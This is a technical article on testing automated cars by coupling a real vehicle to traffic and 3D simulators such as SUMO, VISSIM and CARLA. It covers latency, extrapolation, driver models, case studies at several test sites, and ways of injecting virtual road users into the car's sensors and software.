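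A pure simulation can pause between steps while a slow program finishes, but a real car keeps moving. *Co-simulation* (2017), a survey of methods for linking simulators, points out that every linked program then has to keep up with real time. In *From Code to Road*, the delay rose mid-run when a car-following program started and used more of the computer's capacity. That framework sends steering and acceleration signals every 20 ms and less urgent ones, such as turn signals, every 50 ms.

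If the car receives simulated camera images, the simulator has to render them. On the small-scale test car of Lambertenghi and colleagues, the simulator could render a frame in about 12.5 ms, but the team ran the virtual camera at 20 images a second to match the real one, so a new image came only every 50 ms. Sending object data avoids rendering, but the messages still have to be encoded and transmitted. In Liu and Feng's test, the round trip averaged 31 ms with one virtual car and 102 ms with 100. The share of messages that came back within 100 ms fell from 91.5% with 50 virtual cars to 73.7% with 100.

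Liu and Feng considered a delay short enough if each message arrived before the next one was due, 100 ms later. This keeps messages from queuing, but a virtual car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in 100 ms.

The driving software then needs time to compute. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured 15–20 ms for theirs. Conventional simulation hides this delay by pausing until the software responds, so *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) proposes a simulator that keeps running. If the software takes longer than a simulation step, the simulated car keeps its last steering and pedal command until a new one arrives, as a real car on a track does.

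Waiting between stages adds more delay. If a program reads new data every 100 ms, the data wait 50 ms on average and up to 100 ms. Two such stages in a row, if unsynchronized, add 100 ms on average and nearly 200 ms at worst, not counting transmission time.

| Platform | Simulator update | Messages | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Feng, Lincoln | VISSIM, every 100 ms | every 100 ms | 31–102 ms out and back |
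| Ard and colleagues, Mazda and Nissan | VISSIM, sends its state every 100 ms | every 100 ms each way | measured and corrected during the run |
| Drechsler and colleagues, Smart | CARLA, running asynchronously | pose every 10 ms, planned path every 33 ms | 5 ms radio round trip, 225 ms for the whole loop |
| Quan and colleagues | CARLA with SUMO, about every 17 ms | every 100 ms | 10–45 ms from car to workstation |
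| Lambertenghi and colleagues, small-scale car | about every 17 ms | commands every 50.5 ms | 15–20 ms in the driving software |

The 225 ms in the Smart's row is the time from the braking function triggering to the first measured deceleration. It includes delays from the motors that push the Smart's pedals, the brakes and the positioning unit. The same measurement in pure simulation gave 16 ms, because the simulated car had none of these parts.

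Engineers should remove only the part of this delay that the test set-up adds, because every car takes time to respond to a command. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) warns that traffic simulators such as SUMO, which leave out this response time, can make collision results look too good. The Smart's add-on pedal motors are a borderline case because their delay is physically real but would not occur in a production car.

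### What a delay does to the gap

Suppose the test vehicle is driving at 20 m/s behind a virtual car doing 15 m/s, and data about the virtual car reach the test vehicle 0.2 seconds late. The size and direction of the resulting error depend on what the simulator sends.

If the simulator sends map positions with a 0.2 s delay, the test vehicle subtracts its own current position from the virtual car's old one. The virtual car, travelling at 15 m/s, has moved 3 m since then, so the calculated gap is 3 m too short. If the simulator calculates and sends the gap instead, both positions are equally old. The gap has been shrinking at 5 m/s, so the value received is 1 m too long.

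When an oncoming virtual car travels at 15 m/s, its old map position makes the gap look 3 m too long. If the simulator calculates the gap instead, the gap is 7 m too long, because the two cars approach each other at 35 m/s.

| Virtual car | Simulator sends map positions | Simulator sends relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, 15 m/s in the same direction | 3 m too short | 1 m too long |
| Ahead, stationary | correct | 4 m too long |
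| Oncoming, 15 m/s | 3 m too long | 7 m too long |

If the true gap to the slower car ahead is 30 m, the time to collision is 6 seconds. The car would calculate 5.4 seconds from map positions and 6.2 seconds from relative ones. A car that brakes at a fixed time to collision would therefore brake 0.6 seconds early with map positions, and might pass a test it would fail on the road. A test with a stationary target would not reveal this error, because a parked car's old map position is still correct.

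The error also depends on where the delay arises. The figures for relative positions assume that the simulator had the test vehicle's current pose when it calculated the gap. If the 0.2-second delay occurred on the uplink instead, the simulator would place the test vehicle 4 m behind its real position while the virtual car's position was current, so the gap to a virtual car ahead would look 4 m too long instead of 1 m. A virtual car following the test vehicle would stay 4 m too far back.

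### Correcting for the delay

Corrections start with a time stamp, which records when a position was valid. The receiver subtracts it from its own clock time to get the position's age. Without time stamps, jitter also corrupts any speed calculated from successive positions. A virtual car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between messages sent 100 ms apart. If one message arrives 13 ms late and the next 13 ms early, they arrive 74 ms apart, and the receiver calculates a speed of about 20 m/s.

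Once the software has the age $\Delta$ of a position, it can extrapolate, which means estimating the current position from the last known speed and acceleration:

$$p(t) \approx p(t-\Delta) + v\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta^2$$

In the example this adds 15 × 0.2 = 3 m to the virtual car's old map position and restores the correct gap. Ard and colleagues leave out the acceleration term and take half the round-trip time as the message's age. This accounts for the message's travel time, but not for the time it then stays in use until the next one replaces it.

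Quan and colleagues extrapolate the real car's pose to fill in the frames between its messages. They assume that the car keeps its speed $v$ and its rate of turn $\omega$, which gives the new position as

$$x' = x + \frac{v}{\omega}\big(\sin(\theta+\omega\Delta)-\sin\theta\big), \qquad y' = y - \frac{v}{\omega}\big(\cos(\theta+\omega\Delta)-\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the heading. They also add a small fixed margin to $\Delta$ for delays that the time stamps miss. On a straight road $\omega$ is zero and the formula divides by zero, so software has to switch to straight-line motion. In the short run the curve hardly matters: for a car at 10 m/s on a 50 m bend, a straight-line estimate is only 1 cm out after 0.1 seconds, and 25 cm out after half a second.

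At eight moments one second apart, the digital copy was 1–4 cm from the real car. The team matched the time stamps before comparing positions, so these distances probably reflect errors in the extrapolation and map conversion more than any remaining delay. It is also unclear how much the 10 cm accuracy of the Tongji platform's roadside tracking reflects delay, because the roadside units have a latency of up to 200 ms. At 10 m/s, a car covers 10 cm in 10 ms, so the actual delay must be far below 200 ms, or software must be correcting for it.

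Extrapolation also amplifies measurement noise. If two positions taken 10 ms apart are each wrong by 2 cm in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 4 m/s, and the position extrapolated over 0.2 seconds is off by 0.8 m. *Co-simulation* recommends statistical techniques such as the Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction according to how reliable each one is.

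But smoothing brings back some delay. Quan and colleagues smooth the car's heading by moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. If the fraction were one fifth, at 60 frames a second, the smoothed heading would lag by four frames, or 67 ms, in a steady turn. In a junction turn at 20 degrees per second, it would be 1.3° behind, which would shift a virtual car 60 m away about 1.4 m sideways.

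Extrapolation cannot predict a sudden change. Suppose the virtual car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² just after its last message. For the next 0.2 seconds, the test vehicle's software still assumes that it is moving at 15 m/s. The estimated position is then only 16 cm wrong, but the software has not yet registered any braking. The test vehicle therefore starts to brake 0.2 seconds late and travels an extra 4 m at 20 m/s. If it also brakes at 8 m/s² and would otherwise have stopped just short of the virtual car, it now hits it at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. The crash counts against the test vehicle, although the delay caused it. A sudden lane change has a similar effect, because the extrapolated car stays in its old lane.

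The simulator can avoid the problem for virtual road users that follow a script. It has their whole path in advance, so it can send the position they will have when the message arrives. It cannot do this for reactive virtual drivers, because their paths are not set in advance.

Interpolation is safer when a little delay is acceptable. The software waits for the next message and fills in the motion between two known positions, so a braking car never overshoots. With messages every 100 ms, the positions are at least 100 ms old, which is fine for a display or later analysis but usually too old for an emergency-braking test.

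### On board or beside the track

Running the simulator inside the car removes the radio link, which could otherwise fail during a run. Ard and colleagues connected their simulation computer to the car's control computer by cable. In *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026), one wired link had an average delay of 0.66 ms.

Drechsler and colleagues argue against moving the simulation on board. Their radio link accounted for about 2% of the loop's delay, so removing it would hardly have helped, and a computer beside the track can be larger and serve several vehicles. Their averages support this, but the link's delay had a mean of 5 ms and a standard deviation of 6 ms, and they acknowledge that this instability limits real-time uses. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025)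 reports a median delay above 750 ms for a remotely driven car, again mostly from the mechanics, in this case the steering motor and its controller. Wi-Fi had the lower median there, but 5G produced fewer long delays, and that steadiness may make it better for a control loop.

Running the simulation far from the car adds delay. When Quan and colleagues ran all their simulators on a cloud server, transferring the data took 400–1,000 ms in total. When they ran the simulation on a workstation near the car and sent only brief position data through the cloud, it took 100–300 ms. Even that is too slow for emergency braking, so the loop around the real car has to stay local, and the cloud is better suited to bringing in remote participants.

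Engineers sometimes add delay on purpose. On a real road, cars that share their plans by radio do so with a lag. Ard and colleagues used a cable instead, which removed the lag, so they delayed the messages by 100 ms.

### When delay makes the car oscillate

In a closed loop, a late measurement leads to a late correction. Imagine a test vehicle that sets its acceleration in proportion to the difference between its own speed and that of the virtual car ahead. If $u$ is the difference, $k$ the strength of the response and $\tau$ the delay, then

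$$\frac{du}{dt} = -k\,u(t-\tau)$$

Without delay, the speed difference dies away. With delay, the vehicle keeps braking briefly after it has reached the right speed, becomes too slow, and then accelerates for too long. The speed settles smoothly as long as $k\tau$ is below about 0.37. Above that it swings back and forth, and beyond about 1.57 the swings grow. For a strong response, with 2 m/s² of braking for each 1 m/s of excess speed, these limits correspond to delays of 0.18 and 0.79 seconds. The Smart's delay of 0.225 seconds would be just past the lower limit, and the slowest cloud set-up would be past the upper one.

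The test's delay adds to the car's own response time, so a controller that is stable on the road can oscillate on the track. Cui and colleagues attribute the stronger oscillations in their track tests partly to latency. Uneven timing can have a similar effect even without a long delay. In the pure simulations of Drechsler and colleagues, the car model sometimes updated its position late, and the controller then accelerated the car abnormally to catch up.

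Engineers who connect real electrical equipment to simulated power grids have the same difficulty. *Real-Time Simulation and Hardware-in-the-Loop Approaches for Integrating Renewable Energy Sources* (2017) identifies loop delay as the main threat to stability in these setups and lists extrapolation among the remedies. *Design and Implementation of Scalable Communication Interfaces* (2025) used extrapolation to stabilize a grid simulation that had become unstable because its parts exchanged data at mismatched rates. *Analyzing the coupling process of distributed mixed real-virtual prototypes* (2024), on linking real and simulated vehicle parts, covers only constant delay, the easier case, and leaves out jitter and lost messages.

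On a track, engineers can find out whether an oscillation comes from the test or the car by adding another 50 ms of delay and repeating the run. If the oscillation grows noticeably, the delay in the loop is at least part of the cause.

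## Coupling the car to a traffic simulator such as SUMO or VISSIM

Engineers connect the test vehicle to a traffic simulator so that the virtual cars respond to it. A scripted car can cut in front of the test vehicle but cannot make room for it or queue behind it. Road planners use traffic simulators to estimate how a new junction or signal plan would change queues and travel times. SUMO is an open-source program from the German Aerospace Center, and VISSIM is a commercial one from the German company PTV.

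SUMO and VISSIM represent each car by its position, speed, size and a few numbers that describe its driver's habits, but do not model its tyres or suspension. Kaths et al., in *Co-simulation of the virtual vehicle in virtual traffic*, point out that this simplicity lets a computer simulate hundreds of vehicles faster than real time.

### How a simulated driver chooses a speed

Traffic simulators advance in fixed time steps. In each step the program works out for every vehicle how fast to drive, whether to change lanes and whether to give way. A car-following model sets the speed behind another vehicle. SUMO's default is a modified version of a model that Stefan Krauß published in the 1990s, and Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, trace the modifications. The model starts from a condition for stopping safely:

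$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \le \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

The follower drives at speed $v$ and brakes at $b$, and the car ahead drives at $V$ and brakes at $B$. The gap between them is $g$, not counting the space that drivers leave between stopped cars. The follower also keeps a time margin $\tau$. The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop, and the right side is the distance it has. If both cars brake equally hard, solving for $v$ gives the highest safe speed:

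$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{(b\tau)^2 + V^2 + 2bg}$$

The follower takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, its top speed $v_{\max}$, and the speed it can reach within one time step $\Delta t$ at its maximum acceleration $a$. A random term then makes the driver imperfect:

$$\tilde v = \min\{v + a\,\Delta t,\ v_{\text{safe}},\ v_{\max}\}, \qquad v' = \tilde v - a\,\Delta t\,\varepsilon\,\xi, \qquad x' = x + v'\Delta t$$

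Here $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the imperfection, and $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew in each step. When both cars drive at the same speed, the safe gap is $V\tau$, which is 20 m at 20 m/s with $\tau = 1$ s. Current versions of SUMO use a variant of the safe speed adapted to fixed time steps, which gives slightly different results.

VISSIM's drivers follow models by Rainer Wiedemann that account for the limits of human perception. A driver in these models reacts only once the gap or the difference in speed passes a threshold that a person would notice. With the settings that Ard and colleagues used, a driver at 20 m/s aims to stay about 30 m behind the car ahead (3 m plus 1.35 seconds of driving) and lets the gap grow by up to 8 m before closing up. The simulated drivers therefore drift back and forth behind the car ahead, as people tend to.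 The intelligent driver model (IDM), which SUMO also offers, calculates a smooth acceleration from a desired speed and a desired gap, and holds the gap without drifting.

### The coupling, step by step

Engineers first build the simulator's road network from the map that the car uses. SUMO and VISSIM can both import OpenDRIVE files, VISSIM since version 11 (Sukennik, 2018, *PTV Vissim extension*). Instead of using a map, Ard and colleagues drove the track, recorded the satellite positions and laid the simulated road through the recorded points. This puts the simulated road where the car drove, but it produces only lanes that someone has driven.

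Engineers then add a twin of the test vehicle, with the same length and width, to the simulation. At every time step, an interface program sets the twin's position to the test vehicle's measured position, instead of letting a driver model move it. SUMO accepts such changes through TraCI (Traffic Control Interface), which lets another program read and alter a running simulation.

The interface program can move the twin with the TraCI command moveToXY. According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State*, this command places the centre of the twin's front bumper at the given coordinates, so the program has to shift the measured antenna position forward. The command also takes the heading as a compass direction, so the program has to convert a heading $\psi$ measured anticlockwise from east to $90° - \psi$.

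An option of the command controls how SUMO matches the position to a road. One setting puts the twin on the nearest lane. If that lane isn't on the twin's planned route, SUMO replaces the route with that single stretch of road, and the twin disappears at the end of it unless a new position arrives in the same step. The interface program therefore has to send a position in every step and can't let SUMO run several steps at once. Another setting keeps the exact position, even off the road. A second command, setPreviousSpeed, gives the twin the measured speed, so that other drivers respond to that speed.

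VISSIM's Driving Simulator Interface does a similar job. It was designed to let a person in a driving simulator share the road with VISSIM's traffic, but driving software can take the person's place. The outside program sends VISSIM its vehicle's position and orientation and receives data on the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and signal colours. It can also trigger VISSIM's virtual road detectors, so a traffic light that changes when it detects a car can respond to the real one.

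A separate VISSIM interface, DriverModel, lets outside code drive a virtual car. In each step, VISSIM sends the code information about the car's surroundings, and the code returns an acceleration and any lane change. This suits virtual cars that run their own control software, but it suits the twin less well because the twin has to copy motion that has already happened on the track.

The simulated drivers need no special instructions, because they treat the twin like any other vehicle. If the twin is in front of them, their car-following formula uses its speed and the gap to it. The interface program then collects the vehicles near the twin. In SUMO, a context subscription returns the objects around a chosen object at every step. VISSIM can leave out everything beyond a set radius. The program converts the positions into the test vehicle's own coordinates and passes them to the driving software.

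### One step: the test vehicle brakes hard

Suppose the test vehicle drives at 20 m/s and a virtual car follows at the same speed with a gap of $g = 20$ m. SUMO runs in steps of 0.1 seconds. The follower's margin $\tau$ is one second, and it brakes at no more than 4.5 m/s², SUMO's documented default for cars. The test vehicle now brakes at 8 m/s².

After 0.1 seconds the positioning unit reports 19.2 m/s, and the test vehicle has travelled 1.96 m. The virtual car has travelled 2 m, so $g$ is now 19.96 m. The interface program moves the twin and sets its speed, and SUMO calculates

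$$v_{\text{safe}} = -4.5 + \sqrt{4.5^2 + 19.2^2 + 2\cdot 4.5\cdot 19.96} \approx 19.34\ \text{m/s}$$

The follower would have to brake at 6.6 m/s² to reach 19.34 m/s within one step. Its braking is limited to 4.5 m/s², so it slows only to 19.55 m/s and moves forward 1.96 m. The interface program sends this new position to the test vehicle, and the next step begins.

The follower responds almost entirely to the twin's speed. If the interface program had updated the twin's position but left its speed at 20 m/s, the formula would have given 19.99 m/s, and the follower would hardly have braked.

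The virtual car reaches its braking limit in the first step because the formula assumes that both cars brake equally hard, but the test vehicle brakes almost twice as hard. The test vehicle stops in 25 m. The virtual car starts braking 0.1 seconds later and needs about 46 m, which uses up the entire 20 m gap. Only the extra 2.5 m that SUMO's drivers normally leave between stopped cars prevents a collision. With another 0.2 seconds of delay in the loop, the virtual car would travel 4 m further and hit the test vehicle.

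If engineers give SUMO the twin's true braking ability, the safety condition requires a gap of 39 m at 20 m/s, about two seconds, and the followers keep further back than many real drivers do. It seems better to let the followers brake harder as well. SUMO has a separate limit for emergency braking, and if that limit is 8 m/s², the same follower stops in about 27 m with plenty of room. Anyone counting rear-end collisions should check both the twin's braking ability and the followers' emergency limit before attributing the collisions to the test vehicle.

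### Polite drivers and jumping cars

The Krauß model guarantees that a follower who starts in a safe state stays in one, provided the time step is no longer than $\tau$ and the car ahead brakes as the formula assumes. This guarantee is convenient for road planners, because a crash would block the simulated road and spoil the run. But in a test of an automated car, it removes many of the events the test is meant to provoke. Li, Kusari and LeBlanc (2021), in *A Novel Traffic Simulation Framework for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that simulated drivers with fixed behaviour are mostly too cautious to test a car adequately.

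Polite simulated drivers can also hide the test vehicle's mistakes. For example, the test vehicle might change lanes at 20 m/s, only 8 m in front of a virtual car doing 25 m/s. A simulated driver who reacts within one 0.1-second step and brakes at 4.5 m/s² closes about 3.3 m and stays almost 5 m clear. A person who takes a full second to react closes 5 m before braking and another 2.8 m while braking, which leaves 20 cm. A lane change that seems only slightly rude on the track could therefore be a near miss on the road. Logging how hard the virtual cars brake for the test vehicle would reveal the difference, even without a collision.

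Engineers can make SUMO's simulated drivers worse by adding errors to their estimates of the gap and of the speed of the car ahead, or by letting them decide only every second or so. Other settings make drivers accept smaller gaps or push sideways into an occupied lane. Setting $\tau$ below the time step also produces rear-end collisions. Erdmann and Wagner warn that using these settings to model unsafe driving realistically takes considerable work, since researchers can observe a driver's reactions but not the misjudgements behind them. Alternatively, testers can choose cases that deliberately steer the virtual cars into awkward situations.

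By default, a simulated car in SUMO changes lanes instantly, as SUMO's *SublaneModel* explains. With the standard lane width, it jumps 3.2 m sideways in one step. If the step is 0.1 seconds, the test vehicle's software receives an object with a sideways speed of 32 m/s, which it may discard as an error or treat as a new car. Either way, the test vehicle doesn't get the warning that a real car gives by drifting gradually into its lane.

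A simple setting spreads a lane change over a chosen time at constant sideways speed, so a 4-second change happens at 0.8 m/s. SUMO's sublane model divides each lane into strips, so that cars can also drive off-centre or share a lane with a bicycle, but it needs more computing time.

The strips also help when the test vehicle changes lanes. Under the default model a car occupies one lane at a time, and moveToXY can place the twin in the centre of the nearest lane. When a 1.8 m wide test vehicle moves sideways from the centre of a 3.5 m lane, its side crosses the line after 0.85 m but its centre only after 1.75 m. At 1 m/s sideways, it spends 0.9 seconds partly in the new lane while the virtual drivers there still treat the lane as empty. With the sublane model, the twin can occupy both lanes, and drivers in either lane respond. Jakob (2016) suggested strips as wide as the lane to a SUMO user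 who wanted a car to leave its lane. This lets the twin move sideways and leaves the traffic otherwise unchanged.

SUMO's default time step of one second is far too coarse for testing with a real car, because a virtual car at 20 m/s would jump 20 m at each step. Most couplings use 0.1 seconds. VISSIM can fill in positions and speeds between its own steps when the outside program needs them more often. SUMO's random term also produces small jerks. With a maximum acceleration of 2.6 m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a virtual car's acceleration can change by up to 1.3 m/s² from one 0.1-second step to the next. Real drivers do not do this, and a test vehicle that predicts the motion of the car ahead from its current acceleration may respond to the jerks. Engineers can switch the random term off for such tests.

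Finally, a traffic simulator represents vehicles as positions and sizes on a flat map, so it can produce an object list but no camera images or lidar data. If the test includes perception, a 3D simulator such as CARLA has to run alongside it. SUMO then moves the traffic, and CARLA draws the same cars in the same places and calculates what the test vehicle's sensors would receive.

Li and colleagues connected CARLA to SUMO because they judged CARLA weak at generating traffic. They tested an image-based vehicle detector in the combined simulation, without a real car. The detector found 41% of the vehicles in morning light and 23% at night, a difference that SUMO alone could not have shown. In both conditions, more than 80% of its detections were correct.

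### Mcity, Budapest and Graz

In June 2017 a University of Michigan team connected a self-driving Lincoln at Mcity to VISSIM. *An Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing and Evaluation* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2018) presents the system, and *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*, an IEEE Spectrum article by two of its builders, describes it in more detail. The Lincoln broadcast its position, speed, acceleration and heading ten times a second over DSRC, a radio standard for vehicles that resembles Wi-Fi. Four roadside radios covered the whole 32-acre site and passed the messages to VISSIM. Each virtual car produced the same kind of message, which the radios broadcast to the Lincoln.

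Small errors in the map and the satellite positions sometimes put the Lincoln's twin beside the simulated road, so the team added a matching program to move it back. When the Lincoln stopped, its measured position kept shifting slightly, so the team locked the twin in place until the car moved again.

In one scenario, a virtual train approached a mock rail crossing, and the Lincoln had to stop and wait. In the other, a virtual car ran a red light at a junction where the Lincoln had a green light. The computer controlled the virtual car completely and could vary its behaviour from run to run.

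The builders wrote that the Lincoln could not distinguish the simulated cars from real ones. This is true only of information received by radio, and most cars on real roads do not broadcast it. Like the Mcity test of 2026, the system therefore did not test the Lincoln's perception.

*Vehicle-In-the-Loop Test Environment for Autonomous Driving with Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (Tettamanti, Szalai and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler approach used in Hungary. Slides from Budapest University of Technology and Economics (2023) show a real car that sent its speed to SUMO and braked when it came too close to a virtual car ahead. SUMO received the speed correctly but with a noticeable delay, because the messages were infrequent.

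Speed alone is a weak basis for a twin because the simulator has to calculate the distance travelled from it, so errors accumulate. At 50 km/h, a 1% speed error puts the twin 1.4 m out of position after 10 seconds. The group planned to add satellite positioning and send messages more often. The test confirmed that the link worked, but a single car braking behind another uses little of what a traffic simulator can do.

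Solmaz's *Implementing a Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Testing Methodology for Automated Driving Functions* describes tests near Graz, Austria, of a Ford Mondeo Hybrid on an empty multi-lane track, with SUMO running on a computer inside the car. An OpenDRIVE file defined the road. SUMO's output became object lists and lane data, which reached the control software over the car's internal data network. The software under test, Motorway Chauffeur, kept the Mondeo in its lane, held its distance from other cars and decided when to change lanes. The team also tested how the car adjusted its speed in response to messages from roadside equipment.

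The most useful finding came when the team replaced the simulated object data with data from a real Mobileye camera, and the control signals began to oscillate. The camera's lane data arrived about 300 milliseconds late. When the team added the same delay to their computer model, similar oscillations appeared, and they changed the control software to compensate. The simulated data had been too clean to expose this problem, so the earlier successful runs were weaker evidence than they seemed. Solmaz reports no figures for how closely the runs in virtual traffic matched runs among real cars.

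### Fuel, electricity and the cars behind

Researchers also use cars coupled to traffic simulators to measure whether smoother automated driving saves energy. Ard and colleagues put a petrol Mazda and an electric Nissan Leaf, one at a time, into a single-lane VISSIM circuit with 74 vehicles. The track was long and narrow, and the cars drove at up to 22.3 m/s on the straights and 7 m/s in the U-turns. Each car drove six laps, and the team discarded the first, when the traffic was still starting from rest.

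Their controller planned the car's speed 16 or 17 seconds ahead to avoid unnecessary acceleration and braking. In one version, it predicted the motion of the car ahead from that car's current acceleration. In the connected version, five virtual cars in front used the same controller, and the real car received the plan of the one directly ahead. For comparison, the Wiedemann model and IDM also controlled the real car, as stand-ins for human drivers.

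| What drove the real car | Mazda's average gap | Mazda's fuel | Leaf's electricity | Fuel of the virtual cars behind the Mazda or Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedemann model (baseline) | 28 m | 2.56 L | 4.09 kWh | baseline |
| IDM | 59 m | −15% | −9% | +0.9% |
| Planning controller, no communication | 37 m | −12% | −8% | −0.4% |
| Planning controller, connected | 28 m | −23% | −21% | −4.5% |

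IDM saved energy mainly by following at more than twice the baseline's average gap, a distance that would take up a lot of road if many cars kept it. The connected controller saved the most energy while keeping the Mazda as close to the car ahead as the baseline did.

In separate runs, the test car followed a single virtual car that drove a standard speed profile from US fuel-economy tests, scaled down to suit the track. The savings were larger, up to 32% for the Mazda and 34% for the Leaf. But the connected controller received the virtual car's future movements, which no real driver could supply, so Ard and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound.

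The real cars' fuel savings are good evidence that the controller worked outside simulation. The team estimated the Mazda's fuel use from its engine data. The estimate matched the measured volume in one check and was 6% too low in another, so the 23% saving is well outside the likely error, but the 3-point difference between IDM and the unconnected controller may not be.

The baseline is more doubtful because, under the Wiedemann model, the Mazda accelerated hard out of each U-turn and its engine then burned an unusually rich fuel mixture. Motorways have no U-turns, so part of the saving may come from the shape of the track. The team could not separate that part from the effect of smoother following.

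The fuel savings in the last column are estimates. The team applied a fuel model to the simulated movements of the 11 cars behind the test vehicle, treating them all as mid-sized petrol cars. The 4.5% saving came with six controlled cars in a row, five of them virtual. With only the real car controlled, the saving was 0.4%, which can't be distinguished from chance without repeated runs.

If the stream result is right, eleven cars that each save 4.5% together save about half of one car's fuel, roughly twice the Mazda's own saving. But the result depends on how VISSIM's drivers respond to a car ahead that drives more smoothly, and the team had set those drivers' following distances to match recorded traffic. The circuit also had a single lane, whereas on a motorway other drivers could move into any gap the controller opened and force it to brake again. Testing with one real car can show that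 a controller works with real pedals, delays and engines, but the effect on the stream remains a simulation result.

*Hardware-In-the-Loop for Connected Automated Vehicles Testing in Real Traffic* (Kim, Tay and colleagues, 2019) describes a Berkeley simulation of a 2.5 km road with eight traffic lights in Arcadia, California. VISSIM simulated the traffic using measured volumes, turning counts and signal timings from the real road, and the 3D program PreScan simulated the car's radar. The controller ran on a car's control computer, but the car itself was a mathematical model. The paper does not give a savings figure.

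In the simulated town, the controller slowed for red lights and other cars only by coasting, so it wasted little energy in the brakes. That run used the same model of the car's forward motion for the controller's planning and for the simulated car. In a simpler test with a more detailed car model, the controller had to brake slightly. This mismatch is a good reason to put a real car in the loop. The team left measuring the energy savings and comparing the results with real driving to future work. The hardware allowed them to replace the model with a real car on a roller bench. PTV Group describes a University of Georgia test of a similar energy-saving controller that used a steerable bench with VISSIM traffic.

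### Rules, learned models and people

How realistically a rule-based driver behaves depends on the parameter values in its formula. Kusari, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing SUMO simulator for simulation based testing and validation of autonomous vehicles*, fitted the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to recordings of ordinary drivers in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. This gave a range of values for each parameter, and each new virtual car draws its own values from those ranges. The traffic then varies as real traffic does, while every car still follows a formula that engineers can inspect.

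The fit also produced some unrealistic values. IDM has a setting for the smallest distance a driver keeps, even in a standing queue. On highways, the fitted values were mostly between 65 and 75 m, far more than drivers leave in a real queue. Kusari and colleagues had removed stop-and-go driving from the recordings, so the data contained almost nothing about queues, and the setting probably compensated for something else during fitting. These virtual drivers may behave well at a steady 100 km/h, but in a traffic jam they would leave huge gaps for the test vehicle to move into.

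A learned driver replaces the car-following formula with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. VISSIM's DriverModel interface and SUMO's TraCI both let outside code, such as this network, control a virtual car. The network can learn habits that nobody has written down as a rule, such as edging forward at a junction to claim a turn. But its response is hard to predict or explain when the test vehicle does something rare in the recordings, such as stopping for no visible reason. A Krauß driver's response to the same event follows from a simple formula.

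People can also drive the virtual cars. Ard and colleagues avoided using human drivers because they thought it unsafe for someone to drive a real car among virtual ones, but a person steering a virtual car from a desk is in no danger. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a set-up at Tsinghua University in Beijing, described in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. Eight cars drove in a line round a circuit, four under automatic control and four driven by people at driving simulators. Three of the cars were physical, but they were 1:14 miniatures on a 9 by 5 m table, so the experiment was a scaled-down version of a track test.

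When the lead car briefly changed its speed, the automated cars damped the disturbance and the human drivers amplified it. The lead car then slowed from about 10 km/h to 1 km/h, and three collisions followed, although the drivers knew the scenario in advance and had been told to drive conservatively. Each collision involved at least one virtual car and caused no damage. SUMO's default driver models would almost certainly have avoided all three collisions.

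It is less clear that the collisions represent real driving. The lead car braked at only 0.28 m/s², far more gently than cars usually brake in town, and took about nine seconds to slow down. Drivers of real cars seldom hit a car that slows so gradually. Flat screens, unfamiliar pedals and a poor sense of distance may explain the collisions at least as well as human carelessness, and Dong and colleagues note that miniature surroundings make it harder to get authentic reactions. Repeating the test with the same four people driving real cars at the same low speed would help separate the two explanations.

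Human drivers are also expensive and never drive the same way twice, so an updated version of the software cannot be tested in exactly the same traffic as the old one. They are probably most useful in the one or two virtual cars that interact closely with the test vehicle, with rule-based drivers controlling the rest. The Tsinghua software makes this practical because it can switch a person from one virtual car to another during a run. For example, one person could take over whichever car is waiting beside the test vehicle at a junction.

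## How virtual road users reach the car's software

Engineers can inject virtual road users at several points along the chain from the sensor to the driving decision. The simulator has to imitate every stage before the entry point, and the test doesn't cover those stages.

Zofka's 2025 Karlsruhe dissertation on adding virtual surroundings to test sites, *Entwurf und Entwicklung virtuell erweiterter Testfelder*, compares injection to deliberately feeding faults into a system to find its weak points. It describes the entry point by the fraction $r/s$, where the virtual data enter after $r$ of the $s$ processing stages. This fraction is close to 0 for raw sensor data and close to 1 for a finished list of objects. The higher it is, the more the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about perception.

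| Entry point | What engineers supply | What the run tests | What it bypasses | Computing load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor itself | radio echoes, images on a screen | the whole chain, including the sensor | the real surroundings | high, plus special equipment |
| Raw camera or lidar data | altered images or scans | perception, planning and control | the sensor's own response to the virtual object | high, usually needs a graphics processor |
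| Object list | finished detections | planning and control | most or all of perception | low |
| Radio message | a broadcast position and speed | the radio link, planning and control | all the sensors | low, but the radio channel can fill up |

### Signals for the sensor itself

A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return, and closing speed by the shift in the echo's frequency. A radar target simulator is a box with antennas that stands in front of the car's radar, receives its waves and sends back an altered copy. For a virtual car at distance $d$ and closing speed $v$, the delay and the frequency shift have to be

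$$t = \frac{2d}{c}, \qquad \Delta f = \frac{2vf}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $f$ is the radar's frequency, usually about 77 GHz. For a virtual car 50 m ahead with a closing speed of 5 m/s, the echo has to arrive after 333 nanoseconds with a frequency 2.6 kHz higher. The radar's own electronics then calculate the distance and speed, as they would for a real car.

A radar target simulator needs time to process the signal before it returns an echo. If this takes 100 nanoseconds, the simulator can't simulate anything closer than 15 m, so it can't reproduce the last moments before a crash. The echo also comes from the antenna's position, so simulating a car that cuts in from the next lane requires a moving antenna or a row of antennas.

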